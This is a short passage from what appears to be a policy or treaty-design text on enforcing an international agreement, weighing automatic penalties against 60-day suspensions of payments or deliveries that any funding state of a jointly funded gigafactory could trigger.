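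Automatic penalties can punish an honest operator for a faulty sensor or a lost form. They suit small, clear breaches, such as a missing report. For a serious breach, the agreement could automatically suspend payments or deliveries for 60 days and require the enforcer to publish its decision and reasons before the suspension ends. In a jointly funded gigafactory, any funding state could have the right to start the suspension, so that the host state could not block it to protect its own project.
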